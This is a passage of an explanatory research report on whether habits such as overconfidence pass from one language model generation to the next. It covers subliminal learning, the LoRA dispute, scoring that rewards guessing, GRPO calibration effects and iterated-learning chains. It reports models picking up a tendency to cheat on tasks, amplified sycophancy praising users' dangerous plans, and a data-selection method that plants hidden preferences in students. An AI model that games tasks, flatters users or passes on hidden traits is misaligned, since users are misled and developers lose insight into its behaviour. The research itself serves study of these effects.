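The result is never negative, so the student can't move away from the teacher. The same weights produce both a model's numbers and its answers about animals, so when the student adjusts its weights to match the teacher's numbers, it partly repeats the changes that made the teacher favor owls. A student that started from different weights would match the numbers through different adjustments, which needn't affect its answers about owls.

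The proof doesn't establish how far the student moves. It also concerns teachers whose weights have changed, whereas the owl-loving teacher was only given an instruction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for teachers given instructions. An instruction to love cats shifts a model's internal activations in a roughly constant direction, and the student learns to shift its own in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed that shift while the teacher was writing numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also found that students imitate their teachers' individual activations rather than a broader meaning.

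Some of these experiments tested traits closer to hedging than a favorite animal is. Blank and colleagues pushed teachers' activations toward writing styles such as conciseness and Shakespearean English. The better a push worked on the original model, the more strongly the student picked up the style through numbers. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that aspects of a teacher's wording could pass to a student through an unrelated task with pictures of numbers. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extended the effect to a newly learned skill and a tendency to cheat on tasks, but the results were sensitive to the exact setup. None of these studies tested whether a teacher's hedging or overconfidence would pass to a student.

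These results also don't establish that the base model already had the trait, since the researchers put it into the teacher themselves. Lecture notes from MIT suggest that such training brings out tendencies already latent in the model, which would fit this section's case better. Either way, removing "I'm certain" from an older model's text might not stop its confidence from passing to a successor with the same base. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tracked a preference for owls through ten rounds of training in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* and found that the effect can outlast a single round.

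### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

Many of the experiments with open models used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves each matrix of pretrained weights, W₀, unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank, r, limits how many independent directions the change can take, and α scales the change. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning can adjust 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536. If subliminal learning occurred only with LoRA, developers who update all the weights would have little reason to worry about it.

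Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that subliminal learning depends on LoRA fine-tuning. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at middle LoRA ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models, but they took this to mean that the student learned the teacher's shift too weakly to be noticeable.

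Later work has mostly settled the question against Nief and colleagues, who had used the same learning rate (the setting that controls how large each training step is) for every rank. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, tuned the rate separately for each rank and found that the lowest ranks transferred the preference most. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Training many times on a small dataset didn't have the same effect, so the effect depended on the number of different examples.

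Feng and colleagues reported each student at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, so these figures are better evidence of what can happen than of what usually happens. Still, full fine-tuning on a large synthetic dataset does not guarantee safety.

Nief and colleagues' other main finding is that the effect depends on context, which is a more serious limit. They fine-tuned one student with Qwen's standard system prompt, a short instruction that comes before the conversation. The student's answers named the wolf about 50% of the time with the same prompt and 13% of the time without it. A habit passed on this way might therefore appear only in some settings. Huang and colleagues' counts of near-certain errors also varied greatly with the chat format, though perhaps for unrelated reasons.

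### Whether the bases have to match

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that a new base usually weakens this kind of transfer without eliminating it. Cloud and colleagues' failures with different bases had suggested that a new base would block it. The researchers used small open models whose developers had pretrained them several times, changing the initial random weights, the order of the data or the body of text. A teacher with a favorite animal wrote numbers, and the researchers compared students trained on those numbers with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

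| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia: initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia: data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo: everything | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo: initial weights only | 37% | 2.1 points |
| OLMo: body of text only | 48% | 3.4 points |
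| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 points |

The gains are increases in the probability that a student names the teacher's animal. Even between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, 14% of students beat every control. In Pythia, much of the preference passed through how often each number occurred. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40–92% of the transfer between identical Pythia models remained, compared with 5–36% in OLMo.

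A shared base mattered much less when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, including Qwen2.5 with Qwen3, and sharing a base gave no consistent advantage. But much of this transfer depended on the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names. When the researchers excluded those names from training, almost none of the preference passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

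Ordinary text can also carry a preference between unrelated models. Feng and colleagues review experiments in which a teacher model that favored, for example, the United Kingdom answered everyday questions. Rules and a judge model removed any answer that seemed to reveal the preference, but the preference still reached students from other model families. Follow-up work found that the remaining answers contained subtle traces of the preference, which people and judge models could often identify. Any model that understands the text can learn from these traces, which makes this transfer easier to explain.

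*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) went further and transferred preferences without having the teacher write anything. The method selects pairs from an existing preference dataset. If s is an instruction such as "You really love owls", x is a prompt, and y⁺ and y⁻ are its preferred and rejected answers, each pair gets the score

$$w = \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x, s)}{\pi(y^- \mid x, s)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi(y^- \mid x)}$$

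where π is the teacher's probability. Suppose the teacher normally finds the preferred answer twice as likely as the rejected one, and three times as likely with the instruction. The pair then scores log 3 − log 2, or about 0.41. Training a student on the highest-scoring pairs gives it the preference, even though each pair may look unremarkable. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that, unlike the original number experiments, this works across different student models. An overconfident model that merely helped to filter old preference data might influence a successor in the same way, whatever base the successor had.

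Feng and colleagues found that raising β, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, made this kind of transfer stronger. A developer who raised β to protect a model's hedges from a biased reward could therefore make the model more likely to pick up hidden preferences from the same data.

### Why hedging may not follow the same pattern

Findings about values and favorite animals may be a poor guide to hedging, because later training changes hedging so much. Zhou and colleagues' comparison suggests that preference training shifted GPT-3 from hedges to strengtheners. Huang and colleagues' base models were much better calibrated than their finished versions, and GPT-4 also became less well calibrated in later training. In *Know When You're Wrong*, whether Qwen3-4B ended up well calibrated depended only on the training method. Hedging is also partly a matter of style and tone, and Christian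 and colleagues write that preference training deals effectively with "style, tone, and avoidance of harmful content", even though it leaves differences in values in place.

This is a good reply to the claim that base models already have the overconfidence seen in finished models, since most evidently don't. It is a weaker reply to the claim that a base model can make overconfidence easy to bring out, as OLMo and T5 seem to have done with belief bias.

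For calibration, however, models with different bases have mostly changed in the same direction. All five of Huang and colleagues' models became worse calibrated. If the base mattered as it did for belief bias, some of them might have improved. The base could still help determine how overconfident a model becomes. But these five models also differed in their later training, so we can't separate the two influences by comparing them.

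*The Illusion of Certainty* comes closest to a controlled comparison. Its correction left Olmo-3-7B-Instruct overconfident and Qwen3-8B slightly underconfident, so the starting model clearly affected the result. But both models had already been through their developers' post-training, and the difference may not come from pretraining.

Itzhak and colleagues suggest applying their method to calibration. A researcher could train two base models on each of two preference datasets, then measure how often the four resulting models hedge and how well their confidence matches their accuracy. If models trained on the same preference data behaved alike, a developer could keep the old base model and focus on the preference data. If models with the same base behaved alike, new preference data alone would probably not be enough to change the habit.

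## The case that each generation learns the habit afresh

If ordinary training and testing teach models to guess, a new model might still present guesses as facts even if its developer replaced the raters, reward models, synthetic text and pretrained weights.

The best-known argument for this view comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They argue that pretraining makes some false statements almost unavoidable, and that the usual way of grading models then discourages them from answering "I don't know". They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

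### Why pretraining produces errors

A base model learns to imitate text, and the proof in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* shows that this leads to false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true. The proof compares writing with an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the same source as the training text and half are random falsehoods. A base model can take this test without further training. It counts as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of plausible falsehoods. If V is the set of valid statements and the model misjudges a share m of the test, then the share of its own writing that is false is at least

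$$2m - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

δ measures a mild form of miscalibration, the difference between how often the model assigns its own text a probability above the 1/|E| threshold and how often it does so for real text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss just by rescaling those probabilities.

A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". A model that can't tell valid answers from wrong ones gets half the test wrong, so the lower bound on its error rate is 1 − 2/364 − δ, or about 99% when δ is near zero. The bound is weak for capital cities, which appear so often in the training text that a model can learn them.

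For facts that follow no pattern, the error rate depends on how many of them appear only once in the training text. If many facts appear once, many others probably don't appear at all. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Correction terms in the full bound lower this to about 19% for a billion training examples.

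Each new base model faces this pressure, whatever its predecessor was like. But the proof is about false answers, not overconfidence. A base model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates is perfectly calibrated, even though almost any date it writes will be wrong. Later training could still teach it to abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the paper, makes the same point when it rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable.

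### Why grading rewards a guess

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, and even a guess with a one-in-a-thousand chance scores better on average than abstaining.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 40, one abstains and the other guesses, getting eight right. The model that guesses scores higher, 68 to 60, although it gives 32 wrong answers and the other gives none.

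If a developer wants a model to answer only when its confidence exceeds t, the test should deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The guess with a 20% chance of being right now earns 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points on average, so abstaining is better. The model that abstains still scores 60, but the guessing model's score falls to 68 − 32 × 3 = −28.

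Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some factual errors gets 5 or 6, so a partly invented answer may score higher than "I don't know".

The many tests that reward guessing could explain why it is harder to remove than a verbal tic. A developer can stop a model from opening its replies with "Certainly" by adding one test for it, because the word hardly affects other scores. A test that penalizes guessing would have to outweigh all the tests that reward it.

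Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
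| o4-mini, told to guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

GPT-5-mini could get slightly more questions right than the other model when both guessed, but it scored lower on ordinary accuracy because it usually abstained. Telling it to guess raised its share of right answers by about 6 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by about 56.

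Kalai and colleagues argue that leaderboard scores affect models indirectly, through developers, who choose data, architectures and algorithms partly by how well the resulting models score. To illustrate this, they tested a simple safeguard on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice, checked whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores, so they are approximate.

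| Model | Right, without the check | Wrong, without | Right, with the check | Wrong, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed many more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who cared mainly about accuracy would reject the check. The experiment doesn't establish that developers make such choices, and GPT-5-mini is evidence that they don't always. OpenAI released it even though it abstained on most of these questions and guessing still raised scores on the popular leaderboards.

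The researchers also told the four models the scoring rules. When a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. They may have guessed despite the stated penalty, or they may have estimated their chance of being right at more than 75% when it was lower. Right-or-wrong grading encourages a model to guess, but it less obviously encourages it to misjudge its chances.

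### How later training changes calibration

Evidence that later training harms calibration goes back at least to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and compared the probabilities it gave to A, B, C and D with how often each was right. The probabilities matched the results closely in the pretrained model and much less closely in the finished one, so much of the miscalibration arose during GPT-4's own later training. But that training used human ratings, so the habit could still have been passed on through the preferences of raters or a reward model. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found marked overconfidence in a version of Llama 3.1 8B after direct preference optimization, but this result leaves the same doubt about where the habit came from.

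The GPT-4 report also warns that training on human feedback can leave a model "excessively hedging" on harmless requests. A model's probabilities can evidently become less well calibrated while its wording becomes more cautious.

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers offers a cleaner test, because a program compares each answer with a key and nobody's taste enters the score. In GRPO, a common method, the model makes several attempts at a question, and training compares each attempt's score r with the group's average m and standard deviation σ:

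$$A = \frac{r - m}{\sigma}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose a model abstains on five of eight attempts and guesses on three, one of them correctly. The average score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct guess gets +2.65 and the other seven attempts get −0.38 each. The three guesses total +1.89 and the five abstentions total −1.89, so the model learns to guess more often, although two of its three guesses were wrong. If all eight attempts fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The model therefore learns to guess from questions on which guessing sometimes works, and it may then also guess on questions it has no hope of answering.

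Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested it on a high-school competition. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its calibration error, counting only the bins where it was overconfident, rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though its reasoning improved. But most of the overconfidence was there at the start, because Alibaba had already post-trained the model.

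They argue that this reward makes overconfidence a structural result. For a given question, the average reward is the total probability that the model gives to correct responses:

$$J = \sum_{y \,\in\, \text{correct}} \pi(y \mid x)$$

According to their proposition, any best solution puts all the probability on one correct response, unless training also rewards variety. This is too strong, because a model that divides its probability among several correct responses earns just as much reward. But the reward does push the model to give wrong answers no probability. That is fine on the training questions, because a model that has learned the answer should be certain of it. It becomes a problem on new questions that look similar enough for the model to stay certain but are different enough for it to be wrong.

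Ma and colleagues also show that, in an overconfident model, the changes that most directly raise accuracy work against those that would lower confidence. Answers with higher confidence tend to be right more often, so making right answers more likely also raises average confidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy doesn't have to grow, however, because accuracy rises too.

In Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues' *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, the gap did not grow. The researchers trained three Qwen3 models either by fine-tuning on correct answers or by GRPO. These are the results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, with calibration error in percentage points:

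| Model | Accuracy before | Error before | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Error, fine-tuned | Accuracy, GRPO | Error, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.5% | 29.9 | 68.6% | 7.4 | 73.7% | 24.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.0% | 21.0 | 79.1% | 8.8 | 81.8% | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 16.8 | 81.3% | 6.0 | 83.8% | 14.8 |

GRPO lowered calibration error by 2.0 to 5.5 points, but the models stayed about as confident as before while their accuracy rose by 3.3 to 6.2 points, which is enough to account for the whole improvement. Fine-tuning on the same kind of question nearly eliminated the calibration error, so the training method had a large effect within a single generation.

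Yaldiz and colleagues then looked for the source of the overconfidence in the starting models. They sampled 64 responses to each training question, and in 95% to almost 100% of these the model gave its final answer a probability above 0.99. GRPO could only strengthen responses the model already produced, and almost none of them expressed doubt. This is evidence for inheritance, because the overconfidence was already in the starting weights.

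The result may partly reflect how confidence was measured, though. A model that has just reasoned its way to option B will be nearly certain that the next token is "B", even if it had doubts along the way. The fine-tuned models answered without reasoning first, so the measured probability also meant something different for each training method.

Other studies agree that rewarding correctness alone doesn't produce calibration. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) found that such rewards substantially worsened calibration outside the training subject, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that developers have to train for calibration separately. *Know When You're Wrong* found that fine-tuning Qwen3-4B again after reinforcement learning restored its calibration. A successor could therefore be better or worse calibrated than its predecessor just because its developer put the training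 stages in a different order.

### Errors that unrelated models share

If incentives alone produce overconfidence, models from competing companies should show it, and they do. Ma and colleagues tested models from several families on competition mathematics, and every one had a calibration error above 0.3. The four models that scored below zero on SimpleQA came from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic.

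Unrelated models even make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. Each question on the first had three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would choose the same option a third of the time by chance. In fact, they chose the same one 60% of the time. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

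Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, as inheritance would predict, but accuracy mattered more. On the first leaderboard, sharing a company raised the expected agreement by about 2 points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree on about 74% of their shared errors, even if they came from different companies.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested whether models make such errors confidently, using 46 difficult science questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude gave the same wrong answer, both usually gave it consistently, with average confidence of about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude. All four models in the study got six of the 46 questions wrong. The results are only suggestive because there were so few questions, and one comparison between models, based on 12 shared errors, was not statistically significant.

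These findings support relearning less than they seem to. A shared incentive to guess explains why two models both answer when they don't know, but not why they choose the same wrong answer. They may have been trained on the same misconceptions from the web, or the answer key may be wrong, in which case models, as they improved, would more often give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

The models may also have learned from each other. Olmo 3 trained on text from Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI models, and many developers use the same public preference data, so models with different names and different base models may still have learned from the same sources. The leaderboard questions also required models to choose an answer, so Kim and colleagues' results don't measure abstention or hedging.

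Incentives explain general overconfidence more easily than they explain why models agree on a particular mistake, because models can be overconfident without sharing any specific content. But widely copied text and preferences could also spread overconfidence. Separating the explanations would require models that share incentives and nothing else, or models that share ancestors but face different incentives.

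### Where inheritance and relearning predict different results

The two explanations make different predictions when a developer changes some parts of training and keeps others:

| What changes | What stays | If the habit is inherited | If each generation relearns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained base | Graders and scoring | It weakens if the old weights carried it | It returns |
| Scoring, so that abstaining beats a wrong answer | Weights and old training text | It persists, at least at first | It fades |
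| Base, training text and raters | Right-or-wrong scoring | It fades | It returns |

If a model built on a new base but trained with an old reward model is overconfident, it is hard to tell whether it learned the habit afresh from the incentives or picked it up from the reward model. Olmo 3's Instruct model was still overconfident with a new base and new judges, but it had also been trained on a good deal of text by older models.

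Some evidence bears on the second change. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for saying "I don't know" and found that it directly controlled how models traded accuracy against wrong answers. Moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. Kang and colleagues' model likewise guessed under one set of scores and abstained under another. In these experiments the habit changed with the scoring, as we would expect if each generation learns it afresh.

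*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) is evidence against this view. It found that new incentives work less well when the starting model states nearly the same confidence every time. Reinforcement learning can reward a statement of 40% confidence only if the model sometimes makes one, so rewarding good calibration can do little to change a model that always says 95%. The researchers first had to fine-tune the models to use a wider range of confidence levels.

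Both explanations may be right about the same model. Old incentives could have taught a habit that stays in the weights after the incentives change. In that case, changing the scoring would work slowly or only partly, and a developer who stopped the experiment early would wrongly conclude that scoring didn't matter.

The third change is the most informative, but none of these studies made it. It would be expensive, and training text free of earlier models' influence would be hard to find.

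The wording of a habit may offer an easier way to tell whether a model copied it or learned it afresh. Right-or-wrong scoring can teach a model to guess, but it doesn't reward introducing those guesses with its predecessor's stock phrases. Copying is therefore more likely if a successor hedges with the same unusual phrases on the same topics. If only the overall rate of guessing is similar, the habit could have been copied or learned afresh.

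### When the incentive is itself reused

Developers reuse benchmarks and graders as well as data, which makes inheritance harder to distinguish from relearning. A benchmark that gives no credit for "I don't know" creates an incentive to guess, but developers also pass that benchmark from one generation to the next. Removing it might weaken the habit, just as removing an old reward model might.

A habit learned from a reused training component counts as inherited only if the component contains traces of earlier models or of their raters' tastes. An answer key written by people contains neither. If each generation learns to guess because the key gives a blank and a mistake the same score, it is learning the habit afresh, even if the key is ten years old. But if a reused reward model marks down "I think", the habit it teaches is inherited, because the reward model carries those traces.

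Many graders fall between the two. Several of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed use language models to grade answers, and these graders sometimes accept a wrong answer because it is long. Kalai and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade SimpleQA in their experiments. A grader like this applies a written rule but may also favor confidently worded answers, and a developer who trained a model against it would pass on both the rule and the preference.

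A developer could separate the effect of the scoring rule from that of the old grader by writing a new program that applies the same rule without a language model, then training the successor against that program. If the successor still learns to guess as often, the rule is enough to produce the habit. If it guesses less, the old grader was probably also contributing to the habit.

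## Whether a habit fades, holds or grows over generations

A habit that passes from one model to the next could fade a little at each step, hold steady or grow until it dominates. Most experiments so far have covered only a single step, which can't distinguish these outcomes. If a student model hedges slightly less than its teacher, hedging may disappear over later generations or may soon level off.

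### Learners who learn from other learners

Researchers who study how languages change call this kind of chain iterated learning. Each learner learns a language from the previous learner's speech, then produces the speech the next one learns from. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out how such chains behave in the long run. Each of their learners starts with a prior, the probability it gives each language before hearing anything. It uses Bayes' rule to update the prior on what it hears, then chooses a language at random according to the updated probabilities, called the posterior. If all learners share a prior and can sometimes mistake one language for another, then as the chain gets longer, the probability that a learner speaks a given language approaches that language's prior probability, whatever language the first speaker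 used.

For a language model, the prior stands for everything that makes a habit easy or hard to learn apart from the predecessor's text, including the pretrained weights and the training method. Suppose there are only two kinds of model. A hedging model hedges 60% of its answers and a plain model 10%, and the prior probability of becoming a hedging model is 0.3. Each learner sees one answer from its predecessor. If that answer contains a hedge, the learner's posterior probability for the hedging habit is

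$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.1} = 0.72$$

After a plain answer, the same calculation gives 0.16. A hedging model produces a hedged answer 60% of the time, so its successor is a hedging model with probability 0.6 × 0.72 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.496. For a plain model's successor, the probability is 0.1 × 0.72 + 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.216. Continuing the chain gives these chances of a hedging model:

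| Generation after the first model | First model hedging | First model plain | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6% | 21.6% | 28.0 |
| 2 | 35.5% | 27.6% | 7.8 |
| 3 | 31.5% | 29.3% | 2.2 |

Both columns approach 30%, the prior. The difference between them, which measures the first model's remaining influence, is multiplied by 0.28 at each step. In general, if a is the chance that a plain model has a hedging successor and b is the chance that a hedging model has a plain one, the chance of hedging settles at a/(a + b) and the first model's influence is multiplied by 1 − a − b at each step. Here a is 0.216 and b is 0.504.

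More data slows the loss because it makes the predecessor's habit easier to identify. If each learner gets ten answers instead of one, a hedging model has a hedging successor 93% of the time, while a plain model has one only 3% of the time. The factor rises from 0.28 to 0.90, so about 35% of the first model's influence is left after ten generations. The chain still settles at 30%, but much later. With a hundred answers, the loss per generation would be less than one part in ten million. Since developers train on far more text than that, the theory implies that a habit plainly visible in the text should hardly fade. If it fades quickly in practice, the likely reasons are that students imitate imperfectly or that the text shows little of the habit.

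The outcome also depends on how learners choose between hypotheses. Griffiths and Kalish considered learners who always take the most probable hypothesis, and they note that the usual way of training neural networks can be interpreted as a version of this. In the example with one answer, such a learner becomes a hedging model after a hedged answer and a plain one after a plain answer. The chain then settles at 20% hedging models, as it would for any prior from 15% to 69%. A prior of 10% would only make hedging unlikely in a single model, but this learner would become plain even after a hedged answer, so every successor would be plain.

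In this theory, the first model's influence is inherited, while the level at which the chain settles comes from relearning and depends on the prior that each generation brings to the data. But if the developer passes on the pretrained weights, part of that prior is inherited too. The theory also assumes that each learner learns only from one teacher. Learners that have several teachers, or whose data also reflect facts about the world, can settle somewhere other than the prior.

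### Seven traits and three ways of training

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, built chains of this kind from Qwen3 and Llama 3 models. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. They gave each starting model one of seven traits: sycophancy, misalignment, hopelessness, misanthropy, superstitious optimism, a mystical "bliss" or pessimism about Nvidia's shares. Each model then wrote training data for the next. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each model's answers to 12 questions showed the trait, on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score was at least 15 points above the starting model's in any cycle from the fourth on.

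| Training in each cycle | Traits tested | Weights at the start of each cycle | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on chat answers | All seven | Original model's | Trait held or faded |
| Fine-tuning on documents | Bliss, misalignment, Nvidia | Original model's | Held or faded; 12 of 270 trials amplified |
| Preference training | Bliss, misalignment, misanthropy, optimism | Original model's | Mostly held or faded |
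| Preference training | The same four | Previous model's | Grew, though misalignment only slightly |

In the few cases where a habit grew during fine-tuning, small changes usually stopped the growth. Superstitious optimism grew when the starting model had learned from 24 examples, but fell almost to zero when it had learned from 26. The researchers also repeated some of the runs in which a habit had grown, changing only the random seeds. The habit grew again in 43 of 170 repeats with the same starting model, but in only one of 170 when they also retrained the starting model.

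Larger datasets made traits steadier, as iterated learning predicts. With 250 or 1,000 new examples per cycle, bliss stayed at about the same level, and in some runs it lasted for at least 20 cycles. When a trait grew, the model's answers usually became less coherent. In one run, the optimistic model scored close to the maximum by answering almost entirely in lucky emojis. A developer would notice that, but sycophancy was harder to spot because the amplified models stayed fluent while praising users for dangerous plans.

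Preference training, by contrast, could make a trait grow. In each pair, the preferred answer came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original, so training pushed the next model toward the trait and away from the original's behavior. These pushes accumulated when the researchers continued from the previous model's weights. Optimism and bliss grew in most runs, sometimes to an extreme. Sentences became shorter, but most answers stayed coherent. Continuing from old weights was not enough by itself, since repeatedly fine-tuning one model on its own documents produced no clear growth.

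Under the formula for optimal preference training, the effect of repeated rounds depends heavily on which model each round starts from. If raters choose unhedged answers 55% of the time and β is 1, one round lowers hedging from 20% to 17%. If each round starts from the latest model and penalizes drift only from there, the reductions compound, and hedging falls to 3% after ten rounds. If each round restarts from the original model, hedging stays at 17%. A preference that has little effect in one generation could therefore remove most hedging over a series, provided that the developer kept training the same weights and the preference didn't change.

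These experiments were small. Most cycles of preference training used 40 to 160 pairs, and the researchers trained low-rank adapters instead of all the weights. They also cite an earlier study in which GPT-2's political bias did grow as the model trained on its own articles. Their own results are better evidence about which procedures let a habit grow than about how often habits grow in a company's full training run.

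### Ten generations of owls

A trait is less likely to survive when the training data contain no words. Vo and colleagues extended Cloud and colleagues' owl experiment into a chain of models. They used 90 examples to teach Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, then had it write number sequences. After discarding any replies with words, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest, and that copy wrote the numbers used to train the next. They ran three separate chains this way, each for ten generations.

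The directly taught models named the owl in every answer to a set of questions about animals. Their first successors did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The untrained model never did in 300 attempts. The large initial drop coincided with a change in training data from text about owls to numbers alone, which every later model learned from.

These figures probably overstate how well such a preference survives in general, because the researchers picked two of the three chains for their high data retention. They had trained eight teachers that differed only in random seed. All eight always named the owl, but the share of their number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In another chain, the teacher wrote mostly words, so its successor had little to learn from and the preference didn't pass on.

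The fading also slowed. On average, each generation kept 86% of its predecessor's rate between the first and fifth generations, and 93% between the fifth and tenth. In the two-habit chain, this percentage would be constant. Fading can slow like this in a chain with more possibilities, because whatever fades fastest disappears early. The preference could also be leveling off above zero, and ten generations are too few to tell which explanation is right. A curve that levels off at about 23% fits the rates slightly better than one that falls to zero, but Vo and colleagues treat this leveling off only as a hypothesis.

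They also looked for traces of the preference inside the models. They found the direction in which teaching had shifted the teachers' activations, then measured how far each student had moved in that direction. To avoid circular reasoning, they took the direction for each chain from the other two chains' teachers. In the tenth generation, 57.5% of the teachers' activation shift remained in one of the later layers, compared with 21.1% of their behavior.

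The difference was starker without Qwen's standard system prompt, which all the students had seen during training. Without the prompt, tenth-generation students named the owl in none of 180 answers, yet the shift was still present on all 20 test questions. When the researchers added a tenth-generation student's shift to the activations of the untrained model, also without the prompt, that model named owls in 18.9% of its answers. So the shift could still produce the behavior under conditions where the student never showed it.

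A positive reading doesn't prove that a model has a hidden habit, however. Students in the chain that never passed on the preference also had positive readings with the standard prompt, but adding their shift to the untrained model didn't make it name owls. The method also needs the original teachers, so a developer couldn't use it to find a habit nobody had thought to look for. The researchers also didn't continue a chain from a model that had stopped naming owls altogether, which would show whether such a model can still pass the preference on.

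### What filtering and human text change

In these chains, nobody selected the text for quality or mixed in human-written text. Developers usually do both, and either can change the outcome.

Without any selection, a phrase can disappear by chance. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, studied very simple models that predict each word from the few before it. If a word makes up a share p of the text and a model writes M new words independently, the chance that the word is missing from the new text is

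$$(1-p)^M$$

A word that occurs once in a 100,000-word text has a 37% chance of being lost when a model rewrites the whole text. Its expected frequency doesn't change, because in some other runs it becomes more common. But in a simple model that gives unseen words no probability, a lost word can't return. Riis compares this to genetic drift, in which a rare gene can vanish from a small population without being harmful.

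Phrases disappear faster than words, because a phrase survives only if all its words do, in the same order. Over 12 generations of rewriting Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, the models kept 47% of the distinct words and 21% of the three-word sequences. When they replaced only a quarter of the text in each generation, they kept 86% of the words and 72% of the sequences. Keeping old text slowed the loss but wouldn't prevent it, because earlier models had written more and more of the text being kept. A common hedge such as "I think" is unlikely to disappear this way, but a more informative one, such as "sources disagree about the year", is more likely to.

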